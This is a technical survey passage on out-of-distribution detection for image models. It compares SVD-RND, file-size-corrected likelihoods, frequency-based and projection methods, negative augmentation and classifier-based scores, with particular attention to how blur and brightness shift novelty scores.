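In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) independently tested SVD-RND at another university. They were arguing for a rival score that needs no altered copies, so they had some interest in finding weaknesses in SVD-RND. (The two first authors named Choi are different people.)

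When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA faces, a pairing not included in the original experiments, SVD-RND had an AUROC of only 0.566. Training with cosine and Gaussian copies gave 0.548 and 0.554, and training with noisy copies gave 0.577, so blurring had no advantage over noise. This result is the clearest support for the prediction about detailed images. In Serrà and colleagues' data, faces compress only a little better than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a predictor is unlikely to treat them as blurred copies.

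Choi and colleagues then multiplied the brightness of the faces by factors from 0.2 to 1.8:

| Brightness of the faces | AUROC, SVD-blurred copies | AUROC, copies with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.183 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.303 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.566 | 0.577 |
| 1.2 | 0.733 | 0.794 |
| 1.4 | 0.825 | 0.892 |
| 1.6 | 0.871 | 0.933 |
| 1.8 | 0.893 | 0.950 |

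At 40% brightness, a face gets a higher novelty score than a CIFAR-10 photograph in fewer than one in twelve random pairs. Darkening an unfamiliar face therefore lowers its novelty score under SVD-RND, much as blurring a photograph does under plain RND.

The score's dependence on the norm would explain most of this. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the brightness by 0.4 would cut the score to 16% of its value, whatever the picture shows, and multiplying it by 1.8 would more than triple it. Training against blurred copies does not remove this factor, because truncation barely changes an image's brightness. The norm cannot explain all of it, since SVD-RND's AUROC rises again from 0.075 to 0.183 at the lowest brightness. A face that dark has very little contrast, and the predictor may begin to respond to it as it does to a blurred copy.

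Choi and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind work well only in certain situations and that the copies need delicate tuning. In their brightness test, however, four very different kinds of copy produced nearly the same AUROC at normal brightness and all failed at 40%, so the test does not show that the tuning is at fault. A more direct remedy to try would be rescaling every image to a common norm before scoring it, though this would also hide real novelty in brightness.

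## Other corrections: adjusted scores, high-frequency inputs and other altered negatives

SVD-RND corrects a detector by training it on images with detail removed. Other groups have changed the score, the input or the kind of negative, and each change is based on a different idea of what goes wrong. Some of these corrections fix the inversion for house numbers but fail on busy photographs that the uncorrected detector easily detected.

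### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues treat the negative log-likelihood as a measure of novelty plus a charge for complexity. They remove the charge by subtracting the size of the compressed image:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the image's length after lossless compression, in bits per pixel value, and a higher $S$ means a more novel image.

The score $S$ is also a likelihood ratio, because code length corresponds to probability. It compares a model of the training photographs with a general-purpose model of images, the compressor. The trained model should assign much higher probability than the compressor to familiar photographs, and the gap should be smaller for other images. With equal prior odds, a positive $S$ would favour the compressor, but Serrà and colleagues only rank images by $S$ and do not test zero as a threshold.

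These are their AUROC figures for models trained on CIFAR-10, using the lossless format FLIF:

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
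| CIFAR-10 (new photographs) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

Subtraction reverses the SVHN inversion on both models and helps a lot with faces and road signs. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and on PixelCNN++ it makes TinyImageNet harder to detect.

The Glow figures also overstate how well the method works, because Serrà and colleagues compared the test images with the model's own training images. New CIFAR-10 photographs score 0.618 on this test even though they are in-distribution, so TinyImageNet's 0.716 is only about 0.1 higher than the score for new in-distribution images.

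The AUROC also depends on the compressor. With Glow, switching from PNG to JPEG2000 raises it from 0.787 to 0.974 for SVHN and from 0.710 to 0.875 for TinyImageNet. But when Glow is trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST is 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF.

Serrà and colleagues suggest that larger models make the score more reliable, but their evidence is weak. In one table, the AUROC for SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 as Glow grows, supposedly with PNG as the compressor throughout. Their comparison of compressors gives 0.787 for PNG and 0.950 for FLIF, so the rise may come from a change of compressor rather than from model size.

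### How subtraction can overshoot

Subtracting $L(x)$ with a weight of 1 assumes that each extra bit of compressed length adds one bit to the negative log-likelihood. Suppose it adds only 0.6 bits, and that familiar photographs take $1 + 0.6L(x)$ bits per pixel value under the model, while unfamiliar images take 0.3 bits more, whatever their complexity.

| Image | Compressed length $L$ | Bits under the model | Bits minus $L$ | Bits minus $0.6L$ |
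|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| House number | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Busy unfamiliar scene | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 | 1.3 |

Subtracting $0.6L$ detects both the busy scene and the house number. The plain likelihood misses only the house number, while subtracting all of $L$ misses only the scene, because it removes more than complexity added to the score.

If blurring shortens the familiar photograph's file to 3.0 bits and the number of bits the model needs follows the same line, the model needs 2.8 bits for the blurred copy. Subtracting the full file length gives the blurred copy a score of −0.2, above the original's −0.8, so the detector rates it as more novel. With $0.6L$ subtracted, both images score 1.0. An accurate correction for complexity would therefore remove the preference for blurred images but would not enable the detector to detect blur.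 None of the groups that tested this correction reports scores for blurred photographs.

### Adding a high-frequency channel

Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, start from a different diagnosis. They argue that generative models rely too much on the low-frequency background of a picture and too little on the outlines of objects. They therefore give the model a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue:

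$$x_H = \text{gray}(x) - \text{blur}(\text{gray}(x)).$$

The greyscale image minus its Gaussian blur leaves mostly edges and texture. The model learns the density of all four channels together, and the score again subtracts the length of the image's PNG file. The table separates the effects of the two changes for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Model | OOD images | Likelihood | File size subtracted | Channel added as well |
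|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | 0.070 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| Glow | LSUN | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.129 | 0.737 | 0.831 |
| PixelCNN++ | LSUN | 0.852 | 0.640 | 0.569 |
| VAE | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.907 | 0.854 |
| VAE | LSUN | 0.926 | 0.174 | 0.449 |
| VAE | Random noise | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.925 |

LSUN's fall from 0.890 to 0.114 on Glow is an example of this overshoot. Subtraction accounts for 0.677 of the drop and the new channel for the other 0.099. On the VAE, subtraction makes even pure static look in-distribution.

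This is not visible in the averages. Glow's average AUROC over nine collections rises from 0.221 with plain likelihood to 0.802 with both changes, but seven of the nine consist of images simpler than CIFAR-10's: house numbers, clothing, four sets of handwritten or printed characters, and flat colours. A benchmark with a larger share of busy scenes would have given a much less favourable average.

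The new channel is computed from the colour channels, so it adds no information. A perfect density model would predict it exactly, so any benefit has to come from how imperfect networks handle it. Subtraction removes the penalty for detail, and the VAE's errors in rebuilding the new channel probably restore part of that penalty. That would explain why detection improves for LSUN and noise and gets slightly worse for SVHN. It does not explain the results for Glow and PixelCNN++, which show the opposite pattern.

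Cai and Li varied the weight of the high-frequency channel in the VAE's score. With a weight of zero, the average fell to about the level of subtraction alone, and with a weight of 1.5 it reached 0.927. Fourier and wavelet filters worked about as well as the Gaussian kernel. But their main comparison doesn't include the channel without the subtraction, so it can't show whether high-frequency input alone would correct the inversion. Their diagnosis also fits poorly with the evidence that fine detail already accounts for much of the likelihood.

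### Modelling complexity and latent density together

Osada and colleagues found similar failures when they ran Serrà and colleagues' score. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it reached an AUROC of 0.941 on SVHN but only 0.528 on CelebA, 0.361 on LSUN's living rooms and 0.360 on TinyImageNet. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.875 on TinyImageNet with the same compression format, JPEG2000. This gap is too large to ignore when citing either figure, and it may exist because the two groups trained their flows or prepared their images differently.

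Osada and colleagues' alternative does not fix in advance how complexity and likelihood should combine. They measure two numbers for each training image: its compressed size $C(x)$ and the log-density of its latent point, $\log p(z)$. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a density made of several overlapping Gaussians, to these pairs. If $q$ is the fitted density, the uncertainty score is

$$u(x) = -\log q\big(C(x),\, \log p(z)\big).$$

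An image scores as novel if its combination of complexity (measured by compressed size) and latent density is rare among the training images. Together, the two measures separate both CelebA and SVHN from CIFAR-10, whereas compressed size alone fails for CelebA and latent density alone fails for SVHN. The score leaves out the flow's volume term, which depends heavily on the architecture and is slow to compute for some flows.

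With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC figures were:

| Flow | SVHN | CelebA | TinyImageNet | LSUN bedrooms | Noise in 4 × 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| ResFlow | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| iResNet | 0.875 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.814 | 0.108 |

Glow and ResFlow detect both simple and busy collections, so learning the relationship from the training images avoids the overshoot. The iResNet result shows that the method still depends on the flow. ResFlow also fell below 0.60, the level Osada and colleagues count as successful detection, when trained on SVHN and tested on LSUN's tower images.

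This approach should flag a strongly blurred photograph, because its file would be unusually small for the training set. A busy photograph that loses some detail could have an ordinary file size and go undetected, as it could with a typicality test. The detection experiments use averaged noise and other collections, but no blurred photographs. The approach would also suit random network distillation, whose copying error is not measured in bits, so a file size cannot naturally be subtracted from it. One could fit the mixture to compressed size and copying error instead.

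### Corrections inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can supply its own measure of complexity. Goodier and Campbell use the errors it makes at low noise levels, where fine detail matters most, and subtract them from the errors at all levels. With the sign set so that higher means more novel, their score is

$$u(x) = \bar{E}_{\text{all}}(x) - \bar{E}_{\text{low}}(x),$$

where each $\bar{E}$ is a weighted average of the absolute error in predicting the noise. The weights grow with the noise level, from 0.5 to 1.5.

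For a model trained on FashionMNIST, subtracting the errors at low noise raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.784 to 1.000. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose only from 0.941 to 0.964. The 0.941 is puzzling, because the model's lower errors on SVHN should produce an AUROC below 0.5. A reversed sign in the score would explain it, since the AUROC with the correct sign would be 0.059, close to the values for other likelihood models. Both MNIST and SVHN are simpler than the images their models were trained on. A busy unfamiliar image would have large errors at low noise, and subtracting them could prevent the image from being detected.

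Choi, who had developed SVD-RND with Chung, later took another approach with Lee and other colleagues in *Projection Regret* (2023). They assume that an image's background hides changes in its subject. They add a moderate amount of noise to the image, then remove it in one step with a consistency model, a relative of the diffusion model. The resulting "projection" $\Pi(x)$ keeps the general background but tends to replace an unfamiliar subject with a familiar one. A bridge, for instance, may become a church.

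The distance between the image and its projection includes some change in the background. To estimate that part, they project the projection again and subtract the second distance:

$$u(x) = \mathbb{E}\, d\big(x, \Pi_\beta(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\, d\big(\Pi_\alpha(x), \Pi_\beta(\Pi_\alpha(x))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two noise levels, and the averages are over random noise. If an image is 0.50 from its projection and the second distance is 0.35, the score is 0.15. The distance $d$ is mainly LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a trained vision network extracts.

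Their ablation on CIFAR-10 shows where the improvement comes from:

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS distance to the projection | 0.966 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second distance subtracted | 0.986 | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| Several noise levels combined | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |

The method achieves most of its success on SVHN before the subtraction, which helps mainly where the backgrounds are similar, as with CIFAR-100. With squared pixel distance in place of LPIPS, SVHN's house numbers scored lower than CIFAR-10's photographs, so the inversion depended on how the method compared two images. Features from the consistency model itself also worked, with an AUROC of 0.917 on SVHN, so the improvement does not require a separately trained network.

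The method uses no negatives in training, although Choi and colleagues chose the range of noise levels by checking how well the score detected rotated training images. They did not test blurred photographs. Moderate noise would probably hide the difference between a slightly blurred photograph and a sharp one, and the model would then return a sharp picture some distance from the blurred input. This is a reason to expect the blurred image to score higher, but it needs testing.

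### Negatives that break the layout

A detector trained with altered negatives learns whatever distinguishes them from the originals. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) chose negatives on the assumption that convolutional networks handle local texture well but overall layout badly. A jigsaw negative is a photograph cut into tiles and shuffled. Others have a patch blanked out or combine parts of two photographs. Most of the local detail survives, so the network has to learn how the parts fit together.

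They add these negatives to the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The best possible discriminator depends on the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\lambda\, p_G(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar p(x)},$$

where $p_G$ is the distribution of generated images, $\bar p$ that of the negatives, and $\lambda$ sets the mixture. Before this training, the discriminator gave a photograph and its jigsaw copy almost the same output. Afterwards it separated them clearly. Sinha and colleagues report better anomaly detection as well as better generated images.

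Their proof that the generator still learns the right distribution assumes that no negative could be a real image. Horizontal flips violate this assumption, because a flipped photograph is usually a plausible photograph. On CIFAR-10, using flips as negatives worsened the generator's FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 18.64 to 124.32. Jigsaw negatives improved it from 18.64 to 12.61.

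Mild blur also breaks the rule. Suppose 2% of real photographs are slightly soft, the generator matches the data, and half the negatives in the mixture are blurred copies that look the same as the soft photographs. The ratio $r$ is then 2 for sharp photographs and about 0.04 for soft ones, so the discriminator learns to reject real photographs that are soft.

Jigsaw copies have about as much detail as the originals, so they give a network little reason to react to missing detail. The same is true of the rotated copies in Tack and colleagues' CSI, which teach the network about orientation. Sinha and colleagues' later experiments used five kinds of negative, none of them blurred, so they do not show how blur compares with a broken layout.

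A negative can also be too easy to recognise. *CutPaste* (2021) describes detectors for manufacturing defects that learn to spot altered pictures of normal products. Training on pictures with a plain grey patch gave an area under the curve of 0.713, and the paper suggests the network had found a naive solution. Filling the patch with texture from elsewhere in the same picture made the task harder, and the network generalised better to real defects. Blurred negatives carry the same risk, because a network could learn to spot SVD truncation without learning about natural smoothness.

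### Negatives from an imperfect generator

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers et al., 2025) uses a VAE to produce the negatives. The VAE's reconstructions of training images usually lack fine detail, so a discriminator that learns to reject them should also learn to reject blur. The VAE also generates images from random codes, which are meant to train the discriminator to reject excessive high frequencies. As training proceeds, the negatives become harder to distinguish from real images, and nobody has to choose a blur strength.

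After training, only the discriminator remains. It scores 64 patches of 64 × 64 pixels from each image, and the image's score is their average. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, these were the AUROC figures for three kinds of blur and for JPEG compression:

| Corruption | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.983 | 0.991 |
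| Motion blur | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| JPEG compression | 0.836 | 0.781 |

Blurred photographs receive clearly higher novelty scores than ordinary ones here, even at the weakest setting. Heavier JPEG compression, by contrast, makes an image harder to detect. Compression removes fine detail but can add hard edges between blocks, so the two effects may partly cancel.

There are two reasons for caution about the blur results. First, slightly changing the brightness also gave an AUROC of 0.914, which is surprisingly high for such a small change. Second, the public ImageNet-C files are 224 × 224 pixels, and Caetano and colleagues resized their images to 256 × 256. If they did not enlarge the clean photographs in the same way, the discriminator may have detected traces of file processing in every corrupted image.

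The other reason is that no ablation removes the reconstructions, so the contribution of these blurry negatives is unmeasured. Caetano and colleagues did vary the normalisation, the step that rescales the network's internal features, and the result depends heavily on it. DisCoPatch rescales the features using statistics from all the patches of the image under test. Replacing this with group normalisation, which treats each patch separately, lowered the average AUROC over all corruptions from 0.972 to 0.785. (The paper's abstract gives 0.955 for the full method.)

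### Results on shared tests and current use

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the comparison that most of these methods share, but it no longer separates the good ones. In Choi and colleagues' tables, two earlier diffusion-based detectors already reach 0.992, almost level with Projection Regret's 0.993. The larger differences are on other collections, again with CIFAR-10 as the training set:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet or TinyImageNet |
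|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size subtracted, Glow | 0.950 | 0.736 | | 0.716 |
| File size subtracted, diffusion model | 0.870 | 0.568 | | |
| High-frequency channel, Glow | 0.915 | | 0.114 | |
| Joint model, ResFlow | 0.935 | | 0.919 to 0.941 | 0.935 |
| Projection Regret | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |

Only large gaps in this table mean much, because the test sets differ. Projection Regret's tests used versions of LSUN and ImageNet without the known resizing noise, and left out categories that overlap with the training set. The joint model's tests used three LSUN categories separately.

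Testing a pair of datasets in both directions, with each serving once as the in-distribution set, is a fairer way to check whether a method has swapped one bias for another. If a score ranked the images the same way in both tests, the two AUROC figures would add up to 1. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they add up to 1.154 with a diffusion model's plain likelihood, 1.843 with the file size subtracted and 1.988 with Projection Regret.

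*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) still uses altered negatives, which it makes with jigsaws, erased regions, pasted patches and blended images. Work on likelihood-based scores also continues, including the 2026 study that changes the entropy of a flow's inputs.

DisCoPatch has the most recent broad comparison, on the OpenOOD benchmark with ImageNet photographs. Its average AUROC on corrupted images was 0.972, against 0.913 for the best of eight classifier-based detectors. On images of clearly different subjects, it scored 0.966, slightly below the best classifier-based detector at 0.978. The comparison did not include SVD-RND, the file-size correction, Osada and colleagues' joint model or Projection Regret.

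## Classifier-based detectors and familiar images that arrive blurred

Many detectors take their score from an image classifier that is already in use. Blur usually raises these scores, so the blurred image looks more novel, whereas it lowers the novelty scores from likelihood models and random network distillation (RND). The exceptions among classifier-based scores are mostly those that use distances between features, which can behave very differently from one classifier to the next.

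### Scores taken from a classifier

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, $h$. It then gives each category $k$ a raw score, or logit, $f_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} .$$

The simplest detector takes the largest share, the softmax confidence, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. The energy score, $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, uses all the logits, and a higher value means a more novel image. Other detectors work on the features directly. Some treat a short feature vector (one with a small norm) as novel. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest category average $\mu_c$, allowing for the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features:

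$$u(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

Nearest-neighbour detectors score an image by its distance to the closest training images. ViM combines features with logits, and ReAct clips unusually large features before computing the energy.

Suppose a sharp photograph of a dog gets the logits 6 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. The softmax confidence is 0.976 and the energy is −6.02. If blur halves every feature and the constants $b_k$ are zero, the logits become 3, 1 and 0.5. The confidence falls to 0.821 and the energy rises to −3.20, so both detectors score the blurred photograph as more novel.

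A weaker signal tends to shrink a classifier's response and so lower its confidence, which makes the image score as more novel. It tends to have the opposite effect on RND, where the score is the size of an error and a smaller error means the image is more familiar.

Blur can increase or decrease the distance between an image's features and the average for its class. Suppose the average dog image has a feature vector of length 10 and a particular sharp image of a dog has one of length 14 in the same direction. If blur shortens the second vector to 11, its distance from the average falls from 4 to 1, and the blurred image looks more familiar by that measure even though its logits have shrunk.

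### Measurements on blurred and blank images

The contrast with generative models is clear when blur grows in steps. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) measured how well an ordinary classifier detects motion blur at five strengths. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports the same kind of test for a generative detector on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C. These are the AUROC figures, with the blurred images as the ones to detect:

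| Blur strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, motion blur | 0.587 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.727 |
| Generative detector, defocus blur | 0.418 | 0.265 | 0.157 | 0.128 | 0.067 |
| Generative detector, Gaussian blur | 0.421 | 0.164 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.044 |

The two detectors were tested on different blurs, so only the directions of their results are comparable. As the blur gets stronger, the classifier's novelty scores rise and the generative detector's fall. The generative detector still separates images with Gaussian noise from clean ones perfectly, at every noise strength.

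The classifier still detects blur poorly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, it rejects 11% of images with the mildest motion blur and 30% of those with the strongest.

*KS(conf)* (2018) simulated a camera going out of focus by applying Gaussian filters of ten strengths to 100,000 test images. Confidence values for sharp photographs tend to form a peak near 1. Even weak blur reduced that peak for three standard classifiers, SqueezeNet, ResNet50 and VGG19.

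The earlier paper *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) reports that softmax confidence stays high under distortions such as Gaussian blur, while a confidence measure based on the density of features falls. The two findings can both be true, because a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 flattens the peak near 1 but still leaves the classifier very confident. Softmax confidence therefore tends to fall under blur, but a fixed threshold may not detect it.

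Energy, ViM and ReAct may react more strongly to blur than softmax confidence does. In one example from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), all three ranked a familiar image as more familiar than 99% of a set of unfamiliar ones. After a modest change in the image's appearance, the figure dropped to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, although the classifier still gave the image the same label. The paper also found across larger sets that these newer scores respond more to changes in appearance than softmax confidence does.

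Blank images are the extreme case of lost detail, and feature-based scores can fail completely on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, none of which were blurred photographs. The table gives the percentage of images each detector wrongly accepted. "Pretrained" means the classifier was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Grey | Smooth noise |
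|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained | Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 |

Softmax confidence rejects every black, white and grey image. The Mahalanobis distance rejects them all on one of three classifiers and accepts them all on the other two, so the failure depends on the combination of score and classifier. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of that distance each failed on more than one kind of synthetic image with at least 21 of 26 classifiers.

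A detector's performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. A result for blur on one classifier may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

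Their experiment also separates familiar images that the classifier labelled correctly from those it got wrong:

| Score | AUROC, correctly labelled images against unfamiliar ones | AUROC, wrongly labelled images against unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM compares statistics from many layers of the network. Its score hardly depends on whether the classifier is right, whereas a detector based on softmax confidence flags many misclassified familiar images as novel. Krumpl and colleagues did not test blur separately, but blur causes misclassifications, so softmax confidence should flag a larger share of the blurred images that the classifier gets wrong than of those it gets right.

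### Low frequencies and classification accuracy

Blur does not always make a classifier's answers worse. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the category depends on texture, such as recognising fabrics, kinds of ground, and tissue types under a microscope. They removed cosine-transform frequencies from the training and test images, starting with the lowest, and retrained the classifier after each removal.

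Removing the low frequencies raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. For the ground images, removing only the lowest frequency, the average brightness of each colour channel, raised mean accuracy from 69% to 76% across six training settings. The classifiers had relied on coarse cues such as shading even though the finer texture predicted the category better. Şirin and colleagues call this a low-frequency shortcut.

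They then tested mild fog and mild Gaussian blur:

- Fog mainly changes low frequencies. It cut accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies from the images won back up to 40%.
- Gaussian blur mainly changes high frequencies. Before any removal, accuracy on blurred images stayed close to accuracy on clean ones. After removal, it rose in some cases and fell in others, because the classifier now used texture more effectively but also depended on the detail that blur damages.

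Lower resolution strengthened the shortcut. Shrinking the ground images from 224 to 56 pixels a side raised the lowest frequency's contribution to accuracy from 28% to 47%. The contribution rose from 24% to 35% for the tissue images. CIFAR-10 classifiers relied on a wider range of frequencies and gained only 0.6% from the removal.

The study measures classification accuracy but not novelty scores, so it does not show that a detector would score blurred tissue as more familiar than sharp tissue. It still suggests a limit on classifier-based detectors, because a classifier that ignores fine texture is unlikely to become less confident when that texture disappears.

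### Tests that count degraded images as familiar

Researchers distinguish two ways an image can differ from the training data. A semantic shift changes the content, as when a dog classifier is given a photo of an aeroplane. A covariate shift changes the appearance but not the correct label, as when the dog is out of focus. Ordinary benchmarks either leave out images of familiar classes whose appearance has changed or treat them as OOD.

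Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count blurred images of familiar subjects as in-distribution. In one of their tests, the detector has to accept CIFAR-10 images, the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and other photographs of the same ten subjects, and reject CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The average AUROC was 0.716 for softmax confidence, 0.725 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.659 for energy. Yang and colleagues suggest that some detectors score a corrupted CIFAR-10 picture as more novel than a clean picture of an unfamiliar subject.

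Their own score, SEM, tries to cancel the effect of appearance. It estimates the density of the features $h$ from the last layer and divides by the density of $s$, a set of simple statistics from the first layer that mostly reflect an image's style:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(h) - \log p(s) .$$

A higher SEM means a more familiar image. Blur makes $s$ unusual, and the resulting drop in $p(s)$ offsets the fall in $p(h)$. SEM reached 0.757 on the same test.

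The correction resembles subtracting the compressed file size from a likelihood, and it can overshoot in the same way, because it also raises the scores of unfamiliar images with an unusual style. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, SEM accepted 99.7% of MNIST's handwritten digits as CIFAR-10 pictures. Softmax confidence was only a little better, accepting 93.5% of them, and SEM still had the best average AUROC on images of clearly different content.

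A control experiment by Yang and colleagues explains why ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem. For a classifier trained on MNIST, a score based only on first-layer statistics, without using image content, reached an average AUROC of 0.998 against the most similar unfamiliar collections, better than any of the proper detectors.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran the test at the scale of ImageNet. The familiar images now included corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, drawings and other renditions from ImageNet-R, and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2. These are the AUROC figures for three scores on the same classifier:

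| Score | Hard OOD images, standard test | Hard OOD images, full-spectrum | Easy OOD images, standard test | Easy OOD images, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares features with stored patterns for each category. Most of the other detectors also lost more than 0.10 on the hard images.

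The averages understate how badly softmax confidence does on the altered images. The test has 45,000 ordinary photographs and 50,000 altered ones. Because AUROC is an average over pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, the figure for the altered images alone can be calculated, and it is about 0.47 on the hard OOD images. Softmax confidence therefore ranks an altered familiar image as more novel than an unfamiliar one slightly more often than not. Blur contributes little to this figure, because only about 2,700 of the 50,000 altered images come from the four blur corruptions among ImageNet-C's 15.

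Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting such images is a fault, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call an altered image of a dog unknown, and because rejection wastes any ability the classifier has to recognise it. But the classifier's accuracy falls from 76% on the standard test to 54% on the full-spectrum one, which implies an accuracy of only about 35% on the altered images. The benchmark therefore penalises a detector for rejecting images that the classifier usually mislabels.

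Training can narrow the gap. AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on the hard images from 0.612 to 0.697. Unlike SVD-RND, AugMix trains the network to treat the altered copies as familiar images with their original labels.

Most of these tests alter only the familiar images, so a detector could pass by treating every blurred image as familiar. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) prevents this by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, to both familiar and unfamiliar images, always at the highest strength.

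### Whether a blurred photograph should count as novel

The answer depends on what the system does with a rejected image. Three cases pull it in different directions.

An out-of-focus photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a dog classifier should usually accept it. The amount of blur matters less than the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose a mistake is five times as bad as sending the picture to a person. The system should then reject any picture with more than a 20% chance of being mislabelled. If mild blur raises the error rate to 8% and heavy blur raises it to 40%, the system should accept the mildly blurred photo and reject the heavily blurred one, although both show the same familiar subject.

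A low-resolution medical scan is a harder case because the definition of covariate shift assumes that the label stays the same when the image changes. If the resolution is too low to show a small tumour, the patient still has the tumour, but a classifier could label the scan "healthy" with full confidence. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar content would not flag the scan. A separate check is needed to confirm that the resolution is high enough to show the condition in question, since the same scan may be good enough for finding a broken bone.

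A detector trained on animals should reject both sharp and blurred house numbers, because both are unfamiliar. Blurring can still make the detector wrongly accept one. Likelihood models already tend to score sharp house numbers as more familiar than animals, and blurring would probably raise those scores further.

The blurry or barely recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures that Choi and Chung found among SVD-RND's highest scores belong with the first case. All of them were unaltered test images, so a full-spectrum test would count every rejection as an error. Rejecting a barely recognisable picture is defensible if the classifier is likely to get it wrong, but not if the picture is blurry and still clearly shows a dog. The observation rests on the nine highest-scoring images, whereas a threshold that accepts 95% of the test set rejects 500, and nobody has reported how many of those are merely blurry.

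*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that designers should first decide whether a system should cope with a changed image or flag it. Many real uses call for coping, and the paper's examples include noisy images and images from different hospitals. It also points out that using a classifier's confidence for both purposes creates a conflict, because engineers design classifiers to give the same answer when an image's appearance changes. The better this works, the less the confidence reveals about the change.

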